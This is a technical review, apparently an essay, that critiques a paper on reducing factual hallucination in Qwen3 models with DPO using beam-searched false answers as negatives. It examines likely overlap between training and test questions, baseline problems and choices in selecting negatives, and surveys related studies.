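For Qwen3-8B, DPO alone beat likelihood training by seven points. The hit ratio again fell sharply in both models, but this time accuracy rose.

The type of question probably explains this. About 95% of the questions in the set ask for an industry, a location, a material or a colour. Many things share the same few colours and materials, so 20 common answers may cover most of what a model would wrongly say. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models often fall back on the dominant answer for relations like these, such as red for colour. The premise that popular answers displace rare ones is most plausible for such questions, and a shared pool should lose the least on them compared with a separate list for each question.

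True answers also started closer to the top on the Wikidata set than on PopQA. When a false answer outranked the true one in Qwen3-4B's original list, the true answer's average reciprocal rank was about 0.23 on the Wikidata set, which corresponds to fourth place, and about 0.11 on PopQA, which corresponds to ninth. Lowering a handful of popular answers can bring a true answer from fourth to first much more easily than from ninth.

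The hit ratio is less informative for relations with few possible answers, though. A list of 50 colours would include nearly every common colour, whether or not the model knew anything about the object. The starting hit ratio of 67% is therefore weak evidence that Qwen3-4B knew two thirds of these facts.

The Prob figures are hard to believe if they measure the probability of the answer alone. With both losses, Qwen3-4B answered 46% of the questions correctly, but its average probability for the true answer, with missing answers counted as zero, was only 5.7%. Even if all of that probability came from the questions it got right, its correct answers would have averaged only about 12%, which is very low for a top answer about a colour or a material. Text generated after the answer could have lowered these probabilities, as it may have done in the Yungay example. Whatever the cause, the ranks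 seem more trustworthy than the probabilities.

Likelihood training took Qwen3-4B to 37% but the larger Qwen3-8B only to 31%, although the larger model had started ahead. The theory does not predict this. Liu and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, with no range over repeated runs, so this result and some of the differences between methods could be due to chance variation between training runs.

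### EntityQuestions and instruction-tuned models

On EntityQuestions, the full method raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 16.39% to 28.22% and Qwen3-8B's from 21.45% to 31.39%. The hit ratios rose by 12 and 10 points. These gains are less than half as large as those on PopQA. Training covered about 14 times as many facts, repeated each one fewer times and used smaller steps, so smaller gains would be expected if the models were memorising facts. If the method mainly brought out stored knowledge, the gains might have been larger than on PopQA, because Wikipedia supports every fact in EntityQuestions. The researchers report only the full method for EntityQuestions, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to the negatives.

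The paper describes EntityQuestions as a test at larger scale, with 1.75 million questions and 8.7 million training pairs. However, the counts in its appendix add up to 174,797 questions, about a tenth of that, and its description of the training gives 17,000. The appendix is almost certainly right, because *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (2024) lists 176,560 questions for training, 22,068 for development and 22,075 for testing, or about 221,000 in total. The results may be fine, but the experiment was about a tenth of the stated size.

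Liu and colleagues also compared the base version of Qwen3-4B with the instruction-tuned one, and concluded that base models have more room to learn.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Hit ratio before | Hit ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, base | 13.05 | 37.69 | 31.60 | 66.39 |
| PopQA, instruction-tuned | 10.70 | 33.21 | 24.09 | 60.62 |
| Wikidata set, base | 20.65 | 46.20 | 66.96 | 78.98 |
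| Wikidata set, instruction-tuned | 18.09 | 41.59 | 55.17 | 73.62 |

The figures barely support that conclusion. The base model gained about two points more accuracy on each collection, but the instruction-tuned model gained more in hit ratio on both. The instruction-tuned model's accuracy also improved slightly more relative to its starting level. This suggests that developers don't need access to a base model to use the method.

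### Testing on the facts used for training

The most serious weakness is that Liu and colleagues seem to have tested the models on the same questions whose answers they had taught them in training. The appendix lists 12,518 PopQA questions as the evaluation set. Repeating all of them three times gives 37,554 items, which matches the 38,000 training items that Liu and colleagues report getting by repeating PopQA three times. If they had set aside even a tenth of the questions for testing, the training set would have had about 34,000 items. They don't mention any held-out questions in their account of the experiments.

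The same seems to be true of EntityQuestions. The evaluation table lists 174,797 questions, slightly fewer than the 176,560 in the official training split and about as many as one would expect to remain after removing duplicates. An official test split of 22,075 questions was available, so a proper test would have been easy to run.

The wording of the questions hardly changes between training and testing. In training, the model sees "What is the capital of Arno?" followed by "Florence". In testing, it sees the same question after an instruction to be brief and two solved examples, one of them about the capital of China. A model could pass by memorising which word follows which question. Rephrasing the question, or asking what Florence was once the capital of, could help show whether the model had learned the fact.

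Testing on the training facts is reasonable if the goal is to store a given list of facts, as when a company wants a model to remember its product catalogue. For that purpose, a method that stores more of the list with the same amount of training is useful, and the comparison between the full method and likelihood training alone is fair. But this test can't show that the model hallucinates less in general, or that the training brought out hidden knowledge. Liu and colleagues illustrate their results with the question "Who was the composer of Shaft?", for which the right answer went from a negligible probability to a high one. The question follows a PopQA template, so it was probably in the training data, and fifteen repetitions of the answer would explain the change.

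The comparison with closed commercial models has the same flaw. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, after training, beat much larger closed models on PopQA. Unlike those models, Qwen3-4B had been trained on the test questions and their answers, so we should expect it to score higher even if it is the weaker model.

To test whether the model memorises new facts in training or learns to recall facts it had already stored, the researchers could add invented facts to the training data as a control, such as Ilse Marrant's birth in Ghent. If the model learned these as readily as real facts, most of the gain would be memorisation. If it learned the real facts much faster, it had probably stored something about them already.

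### A test on unseen facts

Yang and colleagues come closest to an independent test, although they weren't trying to replicate the method. They trained three instruction-tuned models on 5,000 PopQA questions and tested them on other PopQA questions. To keep facts the models had been taught out of the test, they searched the training data for questions similar to each test question and had a language model judge whether the two asked for the same fact. They removed 322 test questions and kept 8,689.

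One of their comparison methods was DPO with the true answer as the preferred one. For the negative, they sampled 16 answers to each question from the model and used the most frequent wrong one, which is usually close to the falsehood beam search would rank first. Their experiment gives each question its own negative, and in this respect it is closer to the method Liu and colleagues describe than Liu and colleagues' own experiment is.

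| Accuracy on unseen PopQA questions | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.52 | 21.07 | 16.96 |
| DPO | 24.49 | 21.28 | 17.82 |
| Training on the true answers | 29.52 | 25.74 | 22.07 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.44 | 27.48 | 22.27 |

DPO improved every model by less than one point. Training on the true answers gained five to six points, so teaching a model some facts helps it a little with others. The models may have learned what kind of answer each template requires, or which occupations and genres are common. This gain is far below the 17 to 22 points that Liu and colleagues report for the likelihood term on PopQA. The models, marking and number of repetitions differ, so it would be wrong to subtract one figure from the other, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the published gain is memorisation of the trained facts.

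Another result supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues tracked accuracy on the Natural Questions training and test questions as training went on. Ordinary training on the true answers quickly raised accuracy on the training questions to a high level but did little for accuracy on the test questions. Judged on the training questions alone, it would have seemed to work extremely well. DPO barely changed accuracy on either set.

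This counts against the idea that making a likely false answer less probable is enough for the model to give the true one, at least for facts outside the training data. It doesn't refute the full method, because Yang and colleagues used DPO without a likelihood term and with only one negative per question. Liu and colleagues also found that DPO alone did not help on PopQA. Using both losses together, with several negatives from each question's own list, remains untested on unseen facts.

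Negatives may also help more when they stay up to date. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model answered each question five times at every visit, and training made the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The wrong answers were therefore always ones the model was still giving. On Natural Questions, this gained 13 to 16 points on unseen facts, compared with 1.5 points or less for DPO. On PopQA, it beat training on the true answers by only 0.2 to 1.9 points, so up-to-date negatives don't solve the problem of obscure facts either.

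### Effects on other abilities

Further training on thousands of short factual answers can damage a model's other skills. Liu and colleagues checked for this on five standard tests and reported no noticeable decline in overall performance. The tests were C-Eval and MMLU, which are multiple-choice exams in Chinese and English; MATH and GSM8K, which are sets of math problems; and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the base model's scores on four of them, so readers can check the starting points.

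| Qwen3-4B | Qwen Team, before | Liu and colleagues, before | After the full method | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | – | 50.81 | 49.06 | 29.38 |
| MMLU | 72.99 | 52.39 | 52.01 | 31.76 |
| MATH | 54.10 | 14.46 | 17.22 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K | 87.79 | 83.62 | 80.97 | 0.53 |
| BBH | 72.59 | 71.80 | 66.07 | 4.02 |

The model's score on BBH fell from 71.80 to 66.07, which means it made a fifth more errors. Its score on GSM8K also fell, by almost three points.

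The two tests with reassuring results, MMLU and MATH, had implausibly low starting scores. Liu and colleagues measured MMLU at 21 points below the Qwen Team's figure and MATH at 40 points below. Different prompts can move a score by a few points, but gaps this large suggest that the test setup understated the model's ability, perhaps because the software didn't recognise many of its answers. If so, the unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that the model kept its knowledge, and the gain on MATH may reflect a change in how the model formats its answers. The trained model got worse on BBH and GSM8K, where the starting scores roughly match the Qwen Team's.

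The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning may overstate how well the method preserves other abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the GSM8K score from 83.62 to 0.53, far more than learning some facts normally would. It looks as if the model stopped writing out its working or gave answers that the scoring software couldn't read. The full method also trains on short true answers, through its likelihood term, yet that model kept most of its ability in mathematics. So the collapse probably has more to do with the baseline's setup than with the lack of negatives. A more useful baseline would be training with the likelihood term alone, at the same learning rate and on the same data. This would show whether DPO protects other abilities or harms them further.

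### Replication and use

No other group seems to have published a replication of *PretrainRL*, and the researchers don't appear to have released their code. No large laboratory, including Alibaba, is known to train its models this way. That isn't strong evidence against the method, because it first appeared ten months ago and laboratories rarely disclose their training recipes in such detail. A replication wouldn't be expensive, because the original experiments ran on eight H800 processors, and the smaller Qwen3 models and the question sets are public.

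## Choices in selecting the negatives

Anyone repeating the experiment would have to decide where the wrong answers come from, how to check that they are wrong, how many to use, how likely they should be, and when to replace them. Liu and colleagues compared two sources of wrong answers but report no tests of the other choices. Most of the evidence on those other choices comes from chat, images, mathematics and online shopping, so it applies only partly to short facts.

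### Where the negatives come from

For the Marrant question, beam search would supply Paris and Brussels, wrong answers to which the model itself gives high probability. A list of famous cities would supply Paris, London and New York without any search. Another language model, prompted to invent a plausible birthplace, might produce Antwerp.

Liu and colleagues compared using answers their models favoured as negatives with using answers that are popular by an outside measure. For the popular answers, they ranked the answers in PopQA by popularity and drew each question's negatives at random from the top 10%, keeping everything else the same. Qwen3-4B reached an accuracy of 24.75% with popular answers and 37.69% with answers from its own pools.

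The 13-point gap is large, but the table that reports it gives the wrong starting scores for PopQA. It lists 16.39% for Qwen3-4B and 21.45% for Qwen3-8B, which are the scores the paper gives elsewhere for EntityQuestions. On PopQA, the two models started at 13.05% and 16.32%. It is therefore unclear which dataset's questions the popular negatives were tested on, and the conclusion depends on which it was.

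| Accuracy after training | Popular negatives | Own negatives, PopQA | Likelihood term alone, PopQA | Own negatives, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.75 | 37.69 | 29.97 | 28.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.47 | 48.61 | 38.53 | 31.39 |

If the popular negatives were tested on EntityQuestions, the model's own negatives scored only 3.5 points higher with Qwen3-4B and four points lower with Qwen3-8B. If the test was on PopQA, as the text suggests, popular negatives did worse than no negatives. That could happen if many of them were the wrong kind of answer. The researchers don't mention separating the popular answers by type of question, and if they used a single pool, a question about a film's director might get "France" as its negative. The experiment would then show only that negatives should fit the question, a much weaker result than that they should come from the model.

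Falsehoods written by another model are common in training for longer answers. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, present a method called F-DPO. They started from about 80,000 pairs of chat replies and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each reply as factual or hallucinated. They also had a language model insert plausible false claims into correct replies, which gave them more negatives. Where the preferred reply was false and the rejected one true, they swapped the two. Finally, they changed the loss for pairs with a true preferred reply and a false rejected one:

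loss = −ln σ(β × [gap − λ])

With λ set to 100, training still pushes the true and false replies apart at half its maximum strength when the gap reaches 100. By then, the ratio of the true reply's probability to the false one's has grown by a factor of about 10⁴³. That is a modest change per token over a 200-token reply, but it would be absurdly large for a one-word answer such as "Paris", so a developer shouldn't copy this setting for short facts.

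F-DPO cut the share of Qwen3-8B's replies that GPT-4o-mini rated as hallucinated from 42.4% to 8.4%, compared with 30.2% for ordinary DPO. But Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% before training to 11.6% with F-DPO and 14.2% with ordinary DPO. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, so some of the gain may reflect its biases rather than fewer hallucinations, although its ratings agreed fairly well with human ones (a correlation of 0.8). Chaduvula and colleagues varied the labels, λ and the amount of data, but not the source of the falsehoods, so their results show that written falsehoods can work but not whether they work as well as the model's own.

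Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that training on errors invented by someone else lowers the probability of things the model wasn't going to say and does little to reduce its own errors. They compared published methods for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images. Before preference training, 34.7% of its descriptions in one test contained hallucinations. Two methods that insert invented errors reduced this to 34.3% and 32.2%. A method in which the model writes both the preferred and the rejected description reduced it to 16.2%.

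This fits the argument, but the methods differ in much more than where their negatives come from. HA-DPO, another method on the list, also uses the model's own faulty descriptions as negatives, with corrected versions as the preferred answers, and it left the rate at 35.6%. Yang, Luo and colleagues blame the corrected versions, which the model would have been very unlikely to write. Most of their theory is about the preferred answer. DPO penalises moving far from the reference model, so it struggles to raise the probability of an answer that starts near zero. When they trained the model on the corrected descriptions before DPO, the hallucination rate was 11.6%, compared with 22.6% without this step. Both versions used the model's own descriptions as negatives, so the difference can't come from using negatives the model was likely to write.

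*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, in which Llama-3.1-8B was trained to write more accurate answers of several sentences. Before training, 49.2% of its sentences were correct. Training on pairs of its own answers raised this to 77.5%, while training on pairs from another model, InternLM2-7B, raised it to only 59.4%. But the preferred answers changed along with the rejected ones, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives either.

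*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve, and that once the two answers differ enough, making the rejected one worse brings little. That seems right for chat, where the preferred reply could nearly always be better. With triples, the preferred answer is already correct, and two wrong answers, such as Tokyo and Paris, are equally bad but differ in how often the model gives them.

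The argument for using the model's own errors as negatives is based more on the mathematics of DPO than on experiments. It probably still holds for short facts, where beam search can find these errors with little compute.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) describes a way to get a similar list when a developer can see only the few most probable tokens at each position, as with many commercial services. The model answers once, and the program records the runner-up tokens at each position. The program then asks the model to complete the most probable alternative beginnings. For the film question, the model answers "Steven Spielberg", and the most probable alternatives are "James" (0.25), "Steven Soderbergh" (0.12) and "Maria" (0.10). Together with the original answer, the completions give the same four names as a beam search of width 4.

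### Deciding whether an answer is wrong

The simplest check is to delete any answer that exactly matches the recorded one. If the recorded answer is "Ghent", this leaves "Gent" and "Ghent, Belgium" in the list as false negatives. Matching against a list of aliases, which databases such as Wikidata provide for many names, also removes "Gent". Deleting every answer that contains the recorded one removes "Ghent, Belgium", but it also wrongly removes "New York" when the recorded answer is "York".

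Deleting a wrong answer by mistake does little harm, because the list usually has others. Keeping a correct answer as a negative is much worse, since it trains the model to treat a true statement as false, so it's better to delete any candidate that is in doubt. The candidates at the top of the list need the most careful checking, because a true answer there would do the most damage to the model.

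A correct answer in different words also makes a poor negative because the pair teaches style instead of facts. In one experiment in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), the rejected answer was factually wrong in only about a third of the pairs, and the rest differed only in style. Short answers can have this problem too. If the true answers come from a database as "Ghent" and the negatives come from the model as "Paris, France", the model may partly learn to leave out the country. Writing both answers in the same form avoids this.

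A judging model can catch paraphrases that no list of aliases covers, but it should preferably be a different model from the one in training. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as judges of answers to questions about medical images. The models tended to accept their own wrong answers, and their preference for their own answers over other models' answers was about seven percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong. A model that judged its own beam search list might therefore mark the wrong answers it favours as correct, and the script would delete the most useful negatives. Showing the judge the recorded answer should help a lot, because it then only has to decide whether two names mean the same thing.

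None of these checks helps when a question has a second true answer that the database leaves out. Suppose a database lists Ilse Marrant's occupation as painter, and Marrant also taught at an art school. A model might give these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability | In the database | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| Painter | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| Sculptor | 0.08 | No | No |

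A person may have been both a painter and a teacher, while the reference answer lists only "painter". A script that filters the beam candidates against that reference deletes "painter" and keeps "teacher", which becomes the top negative. Training then lowers the probability of a true answer that the model already knew. If the test also accepts only "painter", the model's accuracy goes up, which hides the problem.

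Beam search is more likely than random selection to pick negatives that are true but missing from the database. An occupation picked at random is seldom true of Marrant, but the occupations to which a good model gives high probability often are. The more accurate the model is, the more of its supposedly wrong answers will be true.

Liu and colleagues kept only the PopQA subjects with a single recorded answer. This removes subjects for which the database lists several answers, but not those for which it lists one correct answer and omits others. Their version of PopQA still has 1,530 questions about genre and 531 about occupation, together about 16% of the total. For example, the database might list a film only as a comedy, though it is also a drama and a romance. If drama and romance are both among the 20 genres in the shared pool, a random draw of five negatives includes at least one of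 them 45% of the time.

EntityQuestions has the same weakness, since about a fifth of its questions ask for a person's child, school, kind of work or type of music, or for the founder of an organisation, and these can easily have several true answers. Questions about birthplaces are much safer because a person has only one, though "Belgium" is still a true answer to where Marrant was born.

The simplest remedy is to sort the relations by whether they allow several answers. For those that do, a developer could use the likelihood term without negatives, or have a model with search access check the top few candidates. Dropping negatives for genre and occupation would probably do less harm than teaching the model thousands of new falsehoods.

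### How many negatives, and how likely

Recommender systems built on language models face a similar problem. They read the titles of products someone has bought and generate the title of the next one. Each prediction has one recorded answer and a large catalogue of alternatives. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, used constrained beam search to list 16 different products from the catalogue at each training step. Only the product the customer actually chose earned a reward. They trained with GRPO instead of DPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares the answers within each list.

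Tan and colleagues then replaced beam search with random sampling and changed nothing else. On a collection of industrial products from Amazon, the right product was among the system's top five suggestions 14.4% of the time with beam search and 12.2% with sampling. As training made the model more confident, random sampling increasingly repeated the same products, while beam search always supplied different ones. Performance also kept improving as they raised the number of products per step from 4 to 32.

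This is probably the best evidence that beam search is a good way to collect several negatives at once, but it doesn't show how many to use with DPO. More negatives take more computation, and if each one forms its own pair, the true answer also appears more often. A fair comparison of one negative with five would have to show the model the true answer equally often. Liu and colleagues didn't try this, and they report results only for five.

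Several negatives can also share a single loss. S-DPO, one of the methods that Tan and colleagues used for comparison, does this. Write r for an answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The joint loss is then

loss = −ln [r(truth)^β / (r(truth)^β + r(negative 1)^β + r(negative 2)^β + …)]

With one negative, the joint loss is ordinary DPO. With several, it pushes hardest against the negatives whose probability has fallen least since training began. Suppose the probability of Ghent has doubled, Paris hasn't changed, and Brussels has dropped to a quarter. With β = 1, the joint loss pushes four times as hard against Paris as against Brussels, and separate pairs push three times as hard. With β = 0.1, the setting Liu and colleagues chose, the ratios are only 1.15 and 1.08, so the joint loss would hardly change how the push is divided. The joint loss also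 depends only on relative change, so at the start it gives the same weight to a negative with a probability of 0.38 as to one with 0.001.

Researchers usually call a negative "hard" if the model has trouble telling it from the right answer, but what this means depends on the task. In mathematics, a hard negative is a solution that is almost correct. *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a problem in which someone buys notebooks at a discount and pays with a $20 bill. The negative works out the discounted total correctly, then subtracts the full price from $20. A wrong answer to a short factual question, such as the wrong city, isn't almost correct in this sense, so a hard negative there is one the model is likely to give.

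Lu and colleagues started with about 600,000 solutions, discarded the trivially right and trivially wrong ones, and built about 10,000 pairs with moderately wrong negatives. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on these pairs and on randomly chosen ones. For a Qwen2.5 model that they had already fine-tuned on mathematics, the results were:

| Percentage of problems solved | GSM8K | MATH |
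|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 76.3 | 65.2 |
| Random pairs | 77.1 | 64.1 |
| Hard negatives | 80.1 | 67.1 |

Hard negatives also beat random pairs for the two other models in the study. But the researchers also gave the pairs in the hard set different weights, so part of the gain may come from the weighting. The negatives came from a 7-billion-parameter model and still helped the smaller one, which suggests that negatives don't have to be a model's own errors to be useful. Lu and colleagues suspect that the small model's own solutions would work better, but they didn't test this.

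The hardest negatives aren't always the best. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) sorted pairs of image descriptions by how much more probable a model found the preferred description than the rejected one, then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each quarter of the pairs separately. The hallucination rate on one test was 35.4% after training on the hardest quarter, 32.3% and 30.5% after the next two, and 32.4% after the easiest. When they instead sorted the pairs by how well each description matched the image, the hardest quarter did best on a different test. The evidence is mixed, but they plausibly attribute the weak results to "rejected" descriptions in the hardest quarter that were actually correct.

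The most likely candidates from beam search include both the most useful negatives and the largest number of false negatives, meaning correct outputs wrongly treated as negatives. Checking these candidates carefully makes more sense than discarding them.

Discarding the easy pairs didn't work well either. Training on all pairs gave a hallucination rate of 35.7%, and dropping the easiest quarter gave 37.8%. Qiu and colleagues got 28.0% by keeping every pair and raising β for the easy ones, from 0.2 to as much as 0.4. Doubling β from 0.2 weakens a pair's effect on the model once the gap exceeds about 4.4, so easy pairs stop influencing the model earlier, while hard pairs continue to influence it.

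But an easy pair in their data still contained a full description that the model could learn from, while a pair that rejects Tokyo as Marrant's birthplace adds nothing to the likelihood term. With short facts, it seems better to drop negatives that the model almost never gives and keep a few likely ones for each question.

### When to renew the list

Liu and colleagues listed their negatives once, before training. Training makes the listed answers rare, and others may take their place, as falsehood B did after one step against A in the four-answer example. A new beam search at that point would rank B first and make it the next negative.

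A list that included both A and B from the start would work just as well. A longer list can therefore partly replace renewal, as long as it already contains the answers that later replace the first ones. Renewal helps when the list lacks those answers, and it also avoids further training on falsehoods that have already disappeared.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) describes a typical schedule. In each round, the current model writes several answers to every question, a judge marks them right or wrong, and the program keeps one preferred and one rejected answer per question for DPO. With ten answers to each of the 12,518 PopQA questions, every round would need about 125,000 judgements. That is feasible if a script can compare the answers with a list of aliases, but expensive if people have to check them.

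Renewing the list at every training step takes much more computation. For this reason, *BEAR* (2026), another method for recommender systems, avoids a full beam search during training. The search can require up to B extra passes through the model per example, where B is the beam width. For short answers, running the search between training rounds, perhaps two or three times in all, would be a reasonable compromise.

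Some evidence suggests that fresh negatives, taken from the current model, help. Tan and colleagues compared three systems that took their negatives from random products, a frozen copy of the model and the current model. The right product was among the top five suggestions 6.6%, 6.9% and 7.8% of the time for toys, and 12.4%, 12.3% and 12.8% of the time for industrial products. The differences are small, and the system with fresh negatives also used a different training algorithm, so they may not be due to the fresh negatives at all.

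Liu and colleagues tried one method with renewed pairs, iterative RPO, which brought Qwen3-4B to 32.5% on PopQA, five points below their full method. This is weak evidence against renewal. Iterative RPO was developed for reasoning problems and normally takes the preferred answers from the model as well, so a question the model never gets right produces no pair. With triples, the correct answer is always available, and only the negatives need renewing.

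Each time developers renew the negatives, they must also decide whether to replace the reference model with the current model. Replacing it resets the gap to zero, so the push against every negative starts again at full strength. If they keep the original, the truth's earlier gains count towards the gap, so the push against a new negative such as B starts out weaker. With β = 0.1 the difference is slight at first, but with β = 1 the weaker push could leave B more likely than the truth.

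Another option is to train on the true answers alone before making the first list. This order worked for Yang, Luo and colleagues, and it means beam search finds only the errors that ordinary training didn't fix. It would also show how much the negatives add.

The check for false negatives has to become stricter with each round. Once the recorded answer ranks first and the worst falsehoods are gone, a larger share of the remaining likely answers will be alternative spellings and second true answers. It also helps to test the model on other questions during training. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, accuracy dropped sharply late in training on the full set of pairs with every loss tried, so the paper reports the best intermediate version of the model.

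### Short answers and long ones

If the short answer "Paris" is wrong, training can safely lower the probability of the whole answer. A paragraph, however, might correctly describe Marrant as a Belgian painter who taught at an art school but wrongly give Paris as the birthplace. If this paragraph is used as a negative, DPO also lowers the probability of the true statements. Training also makes a falsehood more likely when it appears in a preferred paragraph.

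Mask-DPO avoids both problems by leaving these sentences out of the loss. Gu and colleagues had the model write several answers to each question and used another model, trained to detect hallucinations, to mark every sentence as true or false. The answer with the largest share of true sentences became the preferred one, and the answer with the smallest share became the negative. The gap then counts only the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the negative:

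gap = sum over true preferred sentences of ln[P / P_ref] − sum over false rejected sentences of ln[P / P_ref]

In the paragraph about Marrant, only the sentence about Paris would lose probability directly.

On questions about topics that weren't in the training data, ordinary DPO raised the share of correct sentences from 49.2% to 68.4%, and masking raised it to 77.5%. The model that marked the training sentences also graded the test. Masking helped less on FactScore, a separate method that counts individual facts, where 25.6% of facts were correct compared with 23.4% for ordinary DPO.

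Part of the improvement may come from the model saying less. In biographies written by the trained model, the average number of false facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of true facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Most readers would probably welcome this change, though leaving out false facts isn't the same as learning the correct ones.

The mask works on whole sentences, so it can't separate the true parts of a sentence from the false ones. If the model writes "Marrant was a Belgian painter born in Paris" and only the birthplace is wrong, training lowers the probability of "Belgian painter" along with "Paris". Beam search doesn't help much either, because the most probable versions of a long paragraph tend to differ in only a few words and repeat the same errors. For facts that fit into triples, it seems better to break the paragraph into short questions and find negatives for each.

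## Risks of using only the answers a model already favours

A model's most probable answers include only some of its errors. If all the negatives come from these answers, training can miss false answers that the model rarely gives, and it can lower the probability of common answers on questions where they are true. It also treats a fact the model never learned the same way as one it has stored but ranks too low. An evaluation that uses beam search may then miss the same errors.

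### Unusual false answers

Suppose a model attributes Maria Lind's film to Karl Jonsen, an equally obscure invented director. Jonsen isn't among the 20 names the model gives most often across all films, so his name is never used as a negative example.

For a question used in training, this matters less than it seems, because the likelihood term raises the probability of "Maria Lind" and lowers that of every other name. For an unseen question, nothing raises the true answer's probability directly, and the negatives could only carry over as a general drop in the probability of the pool's names. Suppose the model gives Jonsen 0.30, Lind 0.15 and the pool's names 0.20 in total. If the pool's names fell to zero and the other answers shared the freed probability in proportion, Jonsen would rise to 0.375 and Lind to 0.19, so the model would give the same wrong answer more often.

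The size of the problem depends on the relation. In Ni and colleagues' data, ChatGPT gave about 650 different names in 828 wrong answers about film directors. The 20 most common names can cover at most 198 of those errors, or 24%, because each of the other 630 names accounts for at least one. For basketball players' birthplaces, the same calculation gives a limit of 87%. Actual coverage is probably lower for both, and Qwen3's errors may be distributed differently, but a pool clearly suits birthplaces better than directors.

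*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both kinds of error from PaLM 2-S, an older Google model. Asked where Benedict is located, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico and other US states instead of Hubbard County. A pool would probably contain some of these. Asked for the capital of Toledo District, which is in Belize, the model sometimes gave Belmopan, the national capital. Belmopan is an excellent negative for that question, but a pool of popular capitals could easily leave it out.

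Gaps like this may help explain why, in the test by Liu and colleagues, DPO alone improved accuracy on the Wikidata set but not on PopQA. Accuracy for each relation would be better evidence. The remedy, a separate beam search for each question, takes fairly little compute and would find Jonsen and Belmopan.

### Popular answers that are true

If Paris is in the pool of 20 names and is the right answer to 1% of 1,000 questions about birthplaces, it is the preferred answer in 50 pairs, since each question yields five pairs. Each of the other 990 questions has five negatives drawn from the pool, so Paris has a one in four chance of being among them. This makes Paris the negative in about 248 pairs, five times as many.

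If Paris is the right answer to a share p of the questions, the two counts are equal when

5 × p = 5/20 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 1/21, or about 4.8%. The number of draws cancels out, so the balance depends only on the size of the pool. All 20 answers could reach 4.8% only if together they were correct for at least 95% of the questions. So in most pools, some popular answers will be negatives more often than they are preferred. The imbalance is especially large for directors. Someone in the pool who directed four of PopQA's 1,784 films would be the preferred answer in 20 pairs and the negative in about 445.

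These counts exaggerate the danger, because each question names its subject. A model can learn that Paris is wrong for Ilse Marrant and right for someone else. The likelihood term also helps, even in the extreme case of a model that ignores the subject and has a single score for Paris. Over the 5,000 pairs, this term pushes the score up or down with a total force of

5000 × (0.01 − P)

where P is the probability the model gives to Paris. On its own, the term would settle at P = 1%, the true share. With β = 0.1, each DPO pair initially pushes with a strength of 0.05, so the surplus of 198 negative pairs adds a downward force of about 9.9. If the two losses have equal weight, the forces balance at P = 0.8%. That is a modest distortion. With β = 1, the downward force would start at 99, while the likelihood term can supply at most 50. Paris would then keep losing probability until the gaps had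 grown enough to weaken the DPO push.

Real models do use the subject, but what they learn about one subject can affect their answers about others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the countries of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. They then tested the model on the countries of real places that weren't in this training data. After a million invented facts, accuracy on the real places was 39 percentage points below its peak when the invented names were realistic, but at most 4 points below when they were random labels.

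The model also forgot more when its internal representations of the invented names were closer to those of real cities. In a test with 10,000 invented facts, the researchers replaced one or two parts of each realistic name with random characters. The loss was 2.1 points for random labels, 3.8 and 7.2 points for the partly random names, and 10.3 points for fully realistic names.

Kaplan and colleagues' explanation treats the model's knowledge as a memory that links a representation of each subject to an answer. A training step on one subject changes the scores for another in proportion to the overlap between their representations. This suggests that a DPO pair preferring Ghent to Paris as Marrant's birthplace would also lower the score of Paris for a painter who was born there, if the model represents the two painters similarly. The extension to DPO is an inference, because Kaplan and colleagues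 didn't train with negatives.

A test on unseen questions, which Liu and colleagues don't report, could show whether the negatives make the model lose correct answers. A developer would leave out of training some people born in Paris whose birthplace the model reliably gave correctly beforehand, then train one copy with the full method and another with the likelihood term alone. If the first copy got more of these birthplaces wrong than the second, but did no worse on people born in places outside the pool, the negatives would be the likely cause.

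### Facts the model never learned

If a model has never learned that Marrant was born in Ghent, training it to prefer Ghent to Paris has to teach it the fact from scratch. Across many such pairs, the preferred answer is an unfamiliar name and the negative is a familiar one. The model could also learn from this to guess unfamiliar names instead of familiar ones whenever it is unsure.

An experiment in *FLAME* by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) gives some support to this worry. They trained Llama-2 7B to write biographies, using 500 people for training and 183 for testing. In one version of DPO, the model wrote both texts in each pair, and the preferred text was the more accurate one as measured by FactScore. In the other, the preferred text came from the same model with access to retrieved documents, and the rejected text came from the model without them. The documents made the preferred texts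 much more accurate, but training on these pairs made the model less accurate.

| Llama-2 7B | Correct claims | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
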